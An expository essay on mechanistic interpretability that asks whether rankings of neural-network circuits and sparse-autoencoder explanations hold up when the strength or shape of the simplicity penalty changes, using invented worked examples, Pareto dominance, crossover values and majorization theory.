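# Do rankings of neural network explanations survive a change of simplicity penalty?

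## What is ranked, and where the penalty enters

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. A language model does this with millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read an algorithm off them. Researchers therefore build simplified accounts, called explanations, that leave out most of the network. Some explanations are circuits, which are small parts of the network that supposedly carry out a task on their own. Others are dictionaries of sparse features, which describe the network's internal state as a combination of a few learned components.

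There is usually more than one candidate, so researchers have to choose. They want low error, meaning that the explanation departs little from the network, and they want simplicity. Neither will do alone. The full network is a perfect and useless explanation of itself, while an empty circuit is as simple as can be and accounts for nothing. The usual way out is to add the two together:

score = error + λ × complexity

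A lower score is better. Complexity is a size that some rule assigns to the explanation, such as its number of connections, and λ (lambda) sets how much error counts the same as one unit of size. The penalty is λ times complexity.

The researcher chooses the complexity measure and λ. If circuit A outscores circuit B, A may describe the network better, or the chosen λ may happen to favor A. Readers of such comparisons generally assume the first. The question is when one explanation beats another under every reasonable penalty, and when the ranking comes only from the penalty chosen. No paper appears to pose this question in its general form, though much existing work is relevant.

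### Activations and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes text, each of its internal units outputs a number, its activation. The activations at one point in the network, for one token (a word or piece of a word), form a list x. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use often, the main such list has 768 entries. Single entries are often hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations rather than to single units. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", where x might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

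A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small model that tries to recover those directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, give the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first line turns the activations x into a longer list h. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so many entries of h can be exactly zero. The second line rebuilds an approximation x̂ from the few nonzero entries. Each entry of h belongs to one latent, a learned unit with its own direction, stored as a column of W_D. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the word "feature" for the human concept that a latent may or may not capture. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with 12,288 latents, of which 32 are active on an average token.

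The loss has the same form as the score above. Its first term is the squared reconstruction error, and its second is λ times the L1 of h, the sum of the magnitudes of h's entries. Researchers usually want to keep L0 small instead, where L0 is the number of nonzero entries. The list (3, 0, 0.5, 0) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.5. Halving every entry halves the L1 but leaves the L0 at 2.

L1 is used in place of L0 during training because L0 changes in jumps, which leaves no useful gradient, and because minimising L0 exactly is NP-hard. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes L1 as the classical convex substitute for L0. However, L1 also shrinks the strengths of active latents. Take a single latent whose direction has length one, with true strength a and estimated strength h. Minimising (a − h)² + λh gives h = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a true strength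 of 3 is estimated as 2.5, and a true strength of 0.4 as zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested for this shrinkage in trained SAEs by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then re-optimising only the strengths. In SAEs trained with L1, the strengths rose on average, as expected from the calculation.

### Circuits and faithfulness

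A circuit explains a network's behaviour rather than a list of its activations. Researchers represent the network as a graph. In the coarse version, the nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An edge connects two components when one takes the other's output as input. Elimadi's graph of GPT-2 Small has 156 nodes and 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges associated with a particular task. The best-studied task is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

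To find out whether a circuit does the job, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with values that carry no information about the task. The replacement can be zero, or the component's average over a dataset, or its value on a counterfactual prompt in which, say, the two names have changed places. Then they measure how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

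f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of task behaviour, typically the network's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. In an invented example, the full network scores 3, the circuit 2.1 and the empty circuit −3, because the counterfactual prompt favours the other name. Faithfulness is then 5.1/6, or 85%. Without subtracting the empty circuit's score, it would be 2.1/3, or 70%. The distance between faithfulness and 1, here 0.15, can be used as the circuit's error.

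That error depends on how the circuit is tested as well as on the circuit itself. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to small changes in the ablation method, and argues that the method partly defines the task. For example, zero ablation requires the circuit to include the mechanism for deciding to output a name at all, while a circuit tested with mean ablation can leave it out. The level of detail also matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the same circuits in two ways, preserving either only the selected edges or every outgoing edge of every selected node. The second method inflated apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

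These are serious problems, but they concern the error term, not the penalty. Researchers have to settle them first, because if they change both the ablation method and the penalty at once, they cannot tell which one changed the ranking.

### Where the penalty acts

The penalty enters most visibly in training. In an SAE with an L1 loss, the researcher picks the penalty's weight, λ, and the number of active latents follows from it. Gao and colleagues drop the L1 term and use a TopK SAE, which keeps the K largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Its training loss is plain squared error, but the cap is equivalent to a penalty that is zero up to K active latents and infinite beyond, and the researcher still picks K. Some circuit methods also use an L1 penalty. They learn a mask, with one number for each edge, and add the mask's L1 norm to the loss.

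A penalty can also act at selection, after training is over. The clearest case is ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits, introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). ACDC starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output, trying to delete each edge in turn. It measures how far the remaining subgraph's predictions are from the full network's using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If deleting an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes that edge permanently. On one task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

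Conmy and colleagues present τ as a threshold, not a penalty, but a line of algebra connects the two. Consider the score

KL divergence + τ × number of edges

Deleting an edge lowers the second term by exactly τ, so the score falls only when the first term, the divergence, rises by less than τ. ACDC deletes an edge under this same condition, which makes it a greedy search for a low penalised score, with τ serving as λ. It is greedy because it considers one edge at a time and never restores one, and Conmy and colleagues saw a case where the order of visits changed the result. Other methods score every edge once and keep either those above an importance threshold or the top k.

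Selection can be much more informal than this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) builds circuits from latents in a public collection of SAEs, and at each layer uses the SAE whose L0 is closest to 100. This is a sensible working choice, but it is also a simplicity penalty set by hand.

Finally, the penalty enters at evaluation. Two methods rarely produce explanations of the same size, so an evaluator has to choose whether to compare errors at a fixed size or sizes at a fixed error, and which value to fix. Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing SAEs across a range of L0 from 20 to 200. Mueller and colleagues did not want a threshold to affect their comparison of circuit methods, so they measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compute an area from the resulting curve. This is better than picking one size, but the area is a weighted average over sizes,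 and someone still has to choose the weights.

The penalties at these stages can differ. A researcher may train an SAE with L1, select it by L0 and then compare it with a rival on a third measure. The best way to do well on one penalty may even be to train on another. Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak L1 penalty and imposing TopK afterwards is sometimes more efficient than training with a stronger L1 penalty that gives similar sparsity.

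### Robust rankings, reversals and penalty artefacts

In an invented example, two circuits perform the same task. Circuit A has an error of 0.10 and 40 edges, and circuit B has an error of 0.20 and 10 edges. At λ = 0.002 per edge, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.22, so A ranks higher. At λ = 0.005, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.25, so B ranks higher, although the network and both circuits are unchanged. This is a reversal, where changing the penalty changes which of two explanations ranks higher.

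Whether A's lead at λ = 0.002 is robust depends on the admissible class, which is the set of penalties that count as reasonable for the comparison. A ranking of explanations is robust if no penalty in the class reverses it. A's lead is therefore robust if the class contains only values of λ up to 0.003, but not if it extends to 0.005.

A claim that a ranking is robust is definite only if it names the class of penalties over which the ranking holds. If the class contains a single penalty, every ranking is trivially robust. If λ can range from zero to infinity, no ranking of A against B survives, because A is more accurate and B is smaller. A candidate keeps its place above another across that whole range only if it Pareto-dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on both accuracy and size and better on one.

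Elimadi trained two networks from the same copy of GPT-2 Small, one in the standard way and the other adversarially, on inputs perturbed to make it fail. Both solve the indirect object task almost perfectly, but which one has the smaller circuit depends on how faithful the circuit must be. At a required faithfulness of 70%, the standard network needs 512 edges and the adversarially trained one needs 1,000. At 90%, the order reverses, with the standard network needing 4,000 edges and the adversarially trained one 1,000. (These numbers are rough because each is the first size on a coarse grid to reach the target.) The required faithfulness acts as a penalty here because it sets how large a circuit a researcher will accept in return for accuracy.

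Elimadi does not count the 70% result as a comparison of circuits, arguing that a subgraph must recover at least 85% of the behaviour to be a circuit. The admissible class is the right thing to argue about. If it starts at 85%, the adversarially trained network never needs more edges at any target tested, and its lead is robust. The exact cutoff matters little, because the networks also tie at 80%, but the ranking is no longer robust if the class includes 70%.

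A ranking can be worth keeping even if another penalty reverses it. For example, an auditor who has time to inspect only 20 edges has a good reason to weigh size heavily and prefer circuit B, whatever the ranking under other penalties. A ranking is a penalty artefact if another admissible penalty reverses it and there is no independent reason to prefer the penalty that produced it. Such reasons are often scarce. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the view that smaller circuits are more interpretable as a common convention, and notes that even "minimal" has several meanings. Under the weakest, a circuit need only contain some component whose removal breaks its faithfulness. The convention may well be right, but it justifies only penalising size in some way, not a particular weight or method of counting.

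Many researchers believed that neurons, the network's own units, give much larger circuits than SAE latents do, and that a sparse account of a network's computation therefore needs SAEs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had taken the neuron baseline from the output of each MLP block. Using the activations inside the block instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of scoring importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. The supposed advantage of SAEs had come largely from how researchers set up the comparison, specifically their choice of unit and importance score. The penalty was not at fault here, but an unexamined λ can mislead researchers in the same way and is easier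 to overlook.

### Rescoring and refitting

There are two ways to change a penalty. Rescoring keeps the candidate explanations fixed and changes only how they are scored. Refitting trains or selects a new explanation at each penalty, so the comparison is between methods rather than fixed explanations.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a small example of rescoring. One candidate is a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, about 65 of them active per token. The other is a lookup table with a separate latent for every activation that could occur in a text of 128 tokens, so only one is active at a time. By L0, the table is much simpler, with 1 active latent against 65. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose counting bits instead, with 7 bits for each active latent's strength plus log₂ D bits to identify it in a dictionary of D latents. The SAE then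 needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. They print 13,993 bits for the table, apparently a slip, since that is 7 times 1,999 and their formula adds the two, giving about 2,006. With either figure, the SAE is now the simpler candidate.

The table is exact, while the SAE leaves 7% of the variance unexplained. If size is measured by L0, the table is also smaller, so it scores better at every λ. If the same two candidates are measured in bits, the SAE is about 601 bits smaller but has 0.07 more error, so it scores better once λ exceeds 0.07/601, or roughly 0.0001 per bit.

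Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an example of refitting. They built artificial data from five known features, with an average of two active at a time and one feature positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the four other features each absorbed part of the fifth. The slightly stricter penalty thus produced a different dictionary, whose latents no longer match the features.

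Gao and colleagues took trained TopK SAEs and changed K without changing the learned weights. Reconstruction improved as K rose to slightly above its training value, then became substantially worse as K rose further. So the penalty used in training affects the SAE in a way that adjusting K later does not undo.

Dominance arguments apply directly only to rescoring, where each candidate's numbers are fixed and only their weighting varies. If A has less error and fewer edges than B, then A has the lower score at every positive λ, and no experiment is needed to confirm it. Majorization, a partial order on lists of numbers, allows similar comparisons when the penalty changes shape as well as strength, but it too applies directly only to rescoring. Under refitting, error and complexity themselves depend on the penalty, so a method that wins at one λ may produce a quite different explanation at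 the next, and theorems about fixed numbers don't rule that out.

When a ranking flips after refitting, the cause may be either the penalty or the random seed. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that SAEs trained on identical data from different random seeds learn substantially different features. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly under the same conditions and obtained circuits that had different edges but performed the same function.

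Elimadi's comparison involves refitting, since each size has its own circuit and the circuits come from two different networks. Dominance can still be useful after refitting. A researcher can collect every explanation the refits produced, freeze the collection and rescore it under every penalty in the admissible class. Any robust ranking that results applies to those particular explanations, and extending it to the methods that produced them requires repeated runs.

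## Changing the strength of the penalty

With the set of candidates fixed, the simplest change is to vary λ and keep the same complexity measure. A few lines of algebra are enough to solve this case completely. As an example, we use four invented circuits for one task, unrelated to the pair above. A circuit's size is the percentage of the network's edges it keeps, and its error is one minus its faithfulness.

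| Circuit | Size (% of edges) | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 + λ |
| B | 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 3λ |
| C | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 5λ |
| D | 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 6λ |

Each score is a straight line in λ. When λ is zero, there is no penalty for size, so the score equals the circuit's error. The line's slope is the circuit's size.

### Where two circuits change places

Write E for error and S for size. Circuits A and B tie when

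E_A + λS_A = E_B + λS_B

and solving for λ gives the crossover value:

λ* = (E_A − E_B) / (S_B − S_A)

Circuits A and C both score 0.60 when λ = (0.50 − 0.10)/(5 − 1) = 0.10. C ranks higher below that value, and A above it. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a pair of circuits can swap places only once as λ rises. The swap always favours the smaller circuit because its line rises more slowly.

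The crossover value is the reduction in error per percentage point of added size. Moving from A to C reduces error by 0.40 and adds 4 percentage points of size, so the crossover value is 0.10 per point. A researcher who thinks each point of size deserves a larger penalty than that should stay with A.

Health economists compare treatments using much the same quantity, the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. It is a treatment's extra cost over the next alternative, divided by its extra health benefit. Siverskog and Henriksson (2020), in *Mutually Exclusive Interventions in the Cost-Effectiveness Bookshelf*, show that average ratios, which divide each treatment's whole benefit by its whole cost, can mislead when only one of several treatments can go ahead. Average ratios can mislead in the same way when comparing circuits. Faithfulness per percentage point of size is 0.50 for A, 0.20 for B,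 0.18 for C and 0.13 for D, so ranking by this ratio puts A first however much the researcher cares about accuracy. The crossover formula avoids this problem because it uses only differences between circuits.

For circuits C and D, the formula gives (0.10 − 0.20)/(6 − 5) = −0.10. A negative λ would reward larger circuits, so C and D keep the same order for every λ of zero or more.

### Rankings that hold at every strength

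C stays ahead of D because it is better on both counts. In general, A ranks at least as high as B for every λ from zero up exactly when E_A ≤ E_B and S_A ≤ S_B. To prove this, subtract B's score from A's:

d(λ) = (E_A − E_B) + λ(S_A − S_B)

A ranks at least as high as B wherever d(λ) is zero or negative. If A is no worse than B on error and no worse on size, neither bracket is positive, so d(λ) cannot be positive, which proves one direction.

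For the other direction, suppose d(λ) is never positive. At λ = 0 only the first bracket remains, so E_A ≤ E_B. If S_A were greater than S_B, the second term would grow without limit as λ increased, and d(λ) would eventually become positive. So S_A ≤ S_B.

If A is also strictly better on one of the two, it Pareto-dominates B and has a strictly lower score at every positive λ. At λ = 0, they tie if their errors are equal. C's lead over D is 0.10 + λ, so it is always at least 0.10.

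Dominance is a relation between two circuits, so D can be dominated by another circuit and still score better than the rest. At λ = 0.02, D scores 0.32, well ahead of B at 0.46 and A at 0.52, although no circuit dominates A or B.

Researchers sometimes find dominance in real comparisons. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced a circuit search that learns a probability of keeping each edge by gradient descent. On indirect object identification, the search found a circuit with 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.220. This circuit had 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence, and 48% less divergence than the best ACDC circuit of comparable size. Li and Janson report lower error than the rival methods at any given size, on two tasks and under four ablation methods.

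With a result like that, the new method scores better at every λ, at least for the sizes and tasks that Li and Janson tested. Whichever rival circuit scores best at a given λ, the new method has a circuit of the same size with less error, which therefore scores better. Readers can accept the ranking without agreeing on λ.

### Checking a bounded range

Allowing any penalty strength from zero to infinity is very generous, because zero favours the full network and infinity favours the empty circuit. A more realistic admissible class includes only strengths between a lowest value l and a highest value h.

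Checking the two ends is enough to test a ranking over that range. The difference d(λ) is linear, so its value at any point between l and h is a weighted average of its values at l and h. If both of those values are zero or negative, so is every value in between.

*Eclipse* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019), a paper about database searches, proves this and builds a definition on it. One item dominates another over a range of weights if it scores at least as well at every weight in the range. Pareto dominance is the case where the range runs from zero to infinity, and an ordinary weighted score is the case where it is a single point. In the paper's example, one hotel is 1 mile from a conference and costs $600, while another is 8 miles away and costs $500. Neither Pareto-dominates the other. But if a mile is worth between $25 and $200, the nearer hotel scores better at both ends of that range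 and therefore at every value between them.

Now suppose λ may lie anywhere from 0.02 to 0.08, with lower scores being better. Circuit C scores 0.20 against A's 0.52 at the lower end and 0.50 against A's 0.58 at the upper end, so its lead is robust over this class. B scores 0.46 against A's 0.52 at the lower end but 0.64 against A's 0.58 at the upper end, so their order reverses at λ = 0.05.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to several penalty strengths at once. A researcher who penalizes edges and nodes separately, with a range for each strength, has to check the four combinations of end values. With n strengths, there are 2ⁿ combinations.

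The endpoint check also works for picking a winner among many candidates. If one candidate beats all the others at both ends, it beats them all in between. If different candidates win at the two ends, the crossover formula gives the λ at which they tie, and the researcher compares the other candidates' scores there. In the example, C wins at λ = 0 and A wins at λ = 1, and they tie at λ = 0.10 with a score of 0.60. B and D score worse there, at 0.70 and 0.80, so only A and C win anywhere in the range. If B had scored below 0.60, the researcher would repeat the step between C and B and between B and A.

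Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead (2014), in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems*, use this procedure to divide a time series into segments wherever its statistical behaviour shifts. More segments always fit the data better, so they add a fixed penalty for each one and find every division that is optimal for some penalty in a chosen range. There are far too many possible divisions to list, but the method works because their algorithm finds the true optimum at each penalty. ACDC's greedy search is not guaranteed to find the optimum, so even if it returns the same circuit at two thresholds, it may return a different one in between.

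### Supported and unsupported circuits

Circuit B beats A only when λ is below 0.05 and beats C only when λ is above 0.15, so at every λ at least one of them ranks above it. Yet no other circuit dominates B, because A has more error and C and D are larger.

The reason is visible on a plot with size on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis. For a given λ, all points with the same score lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, more steeply when λ is larger. Lower lines have lower scores, so the best candidate is the one on the lowest line. The line through A and C has an error of 0.30 at size 3, where B has an error of 0.40. Because B lies above that line, either A or C has a lower score than B for every λ.

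An undominated candidate is supported if it wins or ties for first place at some positive λ, and unsupported otherwise. A and C are supported and B is not. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) divides supported candidates into those at a corner of the lower boundary and those partway along a straight edge. If B's error were exactly 0.30, it would lie partway along an edge, tying with A and C at λ = 0.10 and losing to one of them at every other λ.

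Unsupported candidates are common. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019) notes that they may be the majority of undominated solutions in problems where the choices are whole numbers. Choosing a circuit is such a problem, since every edge is either in or out. In an example from Haynes and colleagues, solutions with 9, 11, 12, 14 or 15 changepoints are not optimal at any penalty.

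Smooth problems can be worse. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalties in deep learning and give the example of minimising cos x while keeping sin x small, for x between 0 and π/2. The possible trade-offs form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Moving along it always improves one quantity and worsens the other, so no point is better than another on both. But minimising cos x + c sin x always gives one of the two ends, and the answer jumps between them at c = 1.

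*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives a theorem that each undominated solution can be reached with some set of weights if the attainable points, together with everything worse than them, form a convex region (one with no dents in its boundary). There is no reason to expect a handful of separate circuits to meet this condition.

B may not be a poor circuit, even though health economists discard options like it, which they call "extendedly dominated". In Siverskog and Henriksson's example, treatment K costs $100 per patient and yields 5 units of health, L costs $200 and yields 8, and M costs $300 and yields 12. Giving K to half the patients and M to the other half also costs an average of $200 per patient but yields an average of 8.5 units, so L is not worth having.

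The argument needs treatments that can be mixed, and mixing does not work the same way for circuits. A researcher could use circuit A on half the inputs and circuit C on the rest, for an average size of 3% and an average error of 0.30. But anyone trying to understand the result would have to study both circuits, which together contain at least 5% of the edges. Among these four candidates, B is therefore still the most accurate explanation that uses no more than 3% of the edges.

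### Budgets and penalties

Suppose a researcher can study at most 4% of the edges and wants the lowest error within that limit. C and D are too large, and B has a lower error than A (0.40 against 0.50), so the researcher picks B. A colleague who uses the same four circuits, errors and complexity measure but scores the circuits with E + λS will not pick B at any value of λ.

More generally, whether some penalty can recover the solution to a constrained problem is closely related to whether that solution is supported (*Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models*, 2026).

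Every circuit that wins under a penalty also wins under some budget, but the reverse need not hold. If a circuit wins at some positive λ, it has the lowest error of any candidate its size or smaller, because a rival with less error and no more edges would have had a lower score. The operations research paper *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls penalties of this kind "fail-safe" because they may miss a solution, but any solution they find is a true one.

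Nikolova (2016), in *Relationship between the optimal solutions of least squares regularized with L0 -norm*, compares two versions of the problem of approximating a signal using few nonzero coefficients, which is close to the problem an SAE solves. One version caps the number of nonzero coefficients at k, and the other adds a penalty of λ for each. Nikolova shows that critical values divide the λ axis into intervals, and within each interval the penalised problem has the same solutions as the capped problem at one particular k. At a critical value, two values of k tie. The match is essentially complete only if there are as many critical values as levels of sparsity, because otherwise some values of k have no corresponding λ. By the same logic, a cap of K active latents need not have an equivalent penalty per latent, even if the dictionary is fixed.

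Circuit researchers often use limits instead of penalties. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits at 5% of the network's size. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits, looks for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. A circuit like B can win under either kind of limit. However, *MechRL* obtains its ACDC baseline by running ACDC at three thresholds and keeping the smallest circuit that meets the target. The threshold acts as λ, so even an exact search at three thresholds would find at most three circuits, all of them supported. ACDC still had the smallest circuit on nine of the ten behaviours, but smaller ones that meet the target may well exist.

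The difference also matters when comparing methods. If one method produced circuits A and C and another produced only B, the first method's best score would be better at every λ, but it would lose under a budget of 4%. So a win at every λ is weaker evidence than Li and Janson's result, where one method had less error at every size.

Whether to use a budget or a penalty depends on the purpose. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements that are not negotiable and penalties for preferences. The auditor with limited time has a real requirement and should choose B. But if 4% was chosen only because it is a round number, the budget is hard to defend, because one more percentage point of size would cut the error from 0.40 to 0.10. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a hard limit can be sharper than a problem warrants.

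They also point out that budgets make researchers more accountable, because anyone can see when a researcher relaxes a stated limit, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient looks like routine tuning. Lowering λ from 0.11 to 0.09 replaces A with C at the top of the ranking, but few readers would notice that change in a list of settings.

### Reading a crossover value

A reader can use a crossover value to see how far λ would have to move to change the ranking. Suppose a researcher uses λ = 0.08 and reports that C beats A. The crossover is at 0.10, so the ranking holds for any increase smaller than 0.02.

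Whether 0.02 is a lot depends on the units. The crossover is 0.10 if size is a percentage of edges, 10 if it is a fraction between 0 and 1, and about 0.0003 if it is a count of edges in the GPT-2 Small graph, where 1% is about 325 edges. Rescaling the error also changes the crossover. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses values of λ from 0.7 to 0.95, after rescaling its sparsity term to lie between 0 and 1. Comparing those values with 0.08 is meaningless because, as Ramirez and colleagues put it, a coefficient "has no meaning on its own".

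The ratio of the crossover to the chosen λ is more informative. Here it is 0.10/0.08 = 1.25, so C keeps its lead until size counts 25% more heavily than the researcher assumed. A change of units multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But counting nodes instead of edges, or measuring error by KL divergence instead of faithfulness, can change the ratio, because it can alter the circuits' relative positions as well as the units.

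Uncertainty in the measurements also makes the crossover values uncertain. If each circuit's error is known only to within 0.02, the gap between A and C could be between 0.36 and 0.44, and the crossover between 0.09 and 0.11, which is tolerable. But for two circuits whose sizes differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, the same uncertainty moves the crossover by up to 0.4 in either direction. The formula divides by the difference in size, so it is of little use for circuits of nearly equal size, where it is better to compare the errors directly.

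### Is Pareto dominance too demanding?

One objection is that Pareto dominance rarely decides an interesting comparison. Researchers tend to drop a circuit that is both larger and less accurate than another, so they mostly argue about pairs in which one circuit is more accurate and the other is smaller. Dominance ranks only one of the six pairs among the four circuits here.

This is a good objection to demanding dominance, but a researcher can report the range of λ over which each verdict holds. For the four circuits, the full list is short:

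| λ | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | C, D, B, A |
| 0.05 to 0.06 | C, D, A, B |
| 0.06 to 0.067 | C, A, D, B |
| 0.067 to 0.10 | C, A, B, D |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | A, C, B, D |
| above 0.15 | A, B, C, D |

If λ can be anything from 0.07 to 0.09, this table gives a complete robust ranking. For the range 0.08 to 0.12, it still ranks five of the six pairs, all but A and C. Similarly, *cpop* (2022), a software package for finding changes of slope in a signal, can list every solution that is optimal for some penalty in a given range, along with a penalty value that produces it, its fit and its number of changepoints. Its documentation recommends looking at this list when the assumptions behind the default penalty fail.

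A researcher who gives this reply has to defend a range of penalties, and the range can be wide even in fields with a theory of the right penalty. Haynes and colleagues list three standard penalties per added parameter: 2 (Akaike), log n (Schwarz) and 2 log log n (Hannan and Quinn), where n is the number of data points. With 1,000 data points these come to 2, 6.9 and 3.9, so the largest is about three and a half times the smallest. Circuit researchers often have less basis for choosing a penalty. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* sets λ for each task and model from a few preliminary runs. If λ for the four circuits were also uncertain by a factor of three and a half, say from 0.04 to 0.14, only C's leads over B and D would be robust.

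Winning over a wider range of λ is also not stronger evidence for a circuit, unless there is a reason to think that the right λ lies in that range. The width depends on which term of the score carries the weight. C beats A for λ from 0 to 0.10, and A beats C from 0.10 to infinity, so A seems to win nearly everywhere. The researcher could just as well have scored the same circuits by size + μ × error, where μ = 1/λ. This gives the same rankings, but now A wins for μ from 0 to 10 and C wins from 10 to infinity, so C seems to win nearly everywhere.

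## Changing the shape of the penalty

So far each explanation has had one fixed size, and only the weight on that size has varied. But the size usually summarises a list of numbers. For an SAE, the list holds the strengths of the latents on a token. For a circuit, it can hold an importance score for each edge. Many penalties apply a function φ to every entry and add up the results:

penalty = λ × [φ(h₁) + φ(h₂) + … + φ(hₙ)]

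If φ is 1 for any non-zero entry and 0 for zero, the sum is L0. If φ(h) = h, the sum is L1. A square root lies between the two, because it rises steeply at first and then flattens. Changing λ scales every entry's penalty by the same factor, while changing φ alters how much a strong entry counts relative to a weak one and can therefore change which of two lists ranks higher, even if λ and the errors stay the same.

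Here are three invented lists of strengths, each with a total of 12:

x = (9, 2, 1, 0)

y = (6, 6, 0, 0)

z = (10, 2, 0, 0)

| Measure | Sparser when | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | lower | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| L1 | lower | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Shannon entropy (bits) | lower | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Gini index | higher | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| L2/L1 | higher | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Shannon entropy treats each entry's share of the total as a probability p and adds up −p log₂ p. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Gini index comes from economics. Its formula in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) amounts to the average gap between two entries divided by twice the average entry.

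List y is sparser than x by L0 and entropy, but less sparse by the Gini index and L2/L1, and L1 gives a tie. The measures disagree because y has fewer non-zero entries while x has a more dominant largest entry, and each measure weights these properties differently. List z is at least as sparse as both x and y in every row.

### Majorization

The lead that z has does not depend on the choice of these five measures. To see why, sort each list from largest to smallest and keep a running total:

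| List | First entry | First two | First three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| y | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| z | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

One list majorizes another if their totals are equal and the first list's running total is at least as large at every step. So z majorizes both x and y. Neither x nor y majorizes the other, because x has the larger running total after one entry and y has the larger one after two. Wang and Palomar (2011), in *Majorization Theory and Applications*, describe majorization as a precise form of the vague idea that the entries of one list are more nearly equal than those of another.

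The main theorem concerns concave functions, those for which each extra unit of strength adds no more than the unit before it. L0, L1, the square root and −p log₂ p all fit this description. For two lists u and v with equal totals, u majorizes v exactly when

φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ) ≤ φ(v₁) + … + φ(vₙ)

for every concave φ. The theorem carries the names of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, and also of Karamata. According to *A Tale of Three Coauthors* (2023), the first three originally stated their half without a proof, which may not have appeared until their 1934 book, and Karamata proved the converse.

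The first half follows from the effect of moving some strength from a larger entry of a list to a smaller one, without letting the smaller one overtake the larger. Because φ is concave, the smaller entry's φ rises by at least as much as the larger entry's φ falls, so the penalty cannot go down. In z, moving 4 from the first entry to the second produces y, and the sum of square roots rises from 4.58 to 4.90. Moving 1 from z's first entry to an empty one instead produces x, and the sum rises to 5.41.

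Whenever u majorizes v, a finite number of transfers turns u into v. Each transfer moves strength from the last position in the sorted lists where u's entry is larger than v's to the next position where it is smaller, stopping as soon as one of the two entries matches v's. This makes at least one entry match permanently, and the last transfer does so for two, so n entries need at most n − 1 transfers. No transfer lowers the penalty, so v's penalty is at least as high as u's.

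No series of transfers can turn x into y, because y has one fewer non-zero entry than x, and a transfer never makes the smaller of two entries smaller. Transfers cannot turn y into x either, because that would require raising the largest entry, which a transfer cannot do.

For the converse, suppose u's penalty is no higher than v's under every concave φ. This includes the cap φ(t) = min(t, c), which counts each entry's strength only up to c. Since the totals are equal and u has no more strength below the cap than v, u has at least as much above it. Set c equal to u's kth largest entry. Then u's strength above the cap is exactly the sum of its top k entries minus kc, and v's is at least the sum of its top k entries minus kc. So u's top k entries add up to at least as much as v's. This holds for every k, so u majorizes v.

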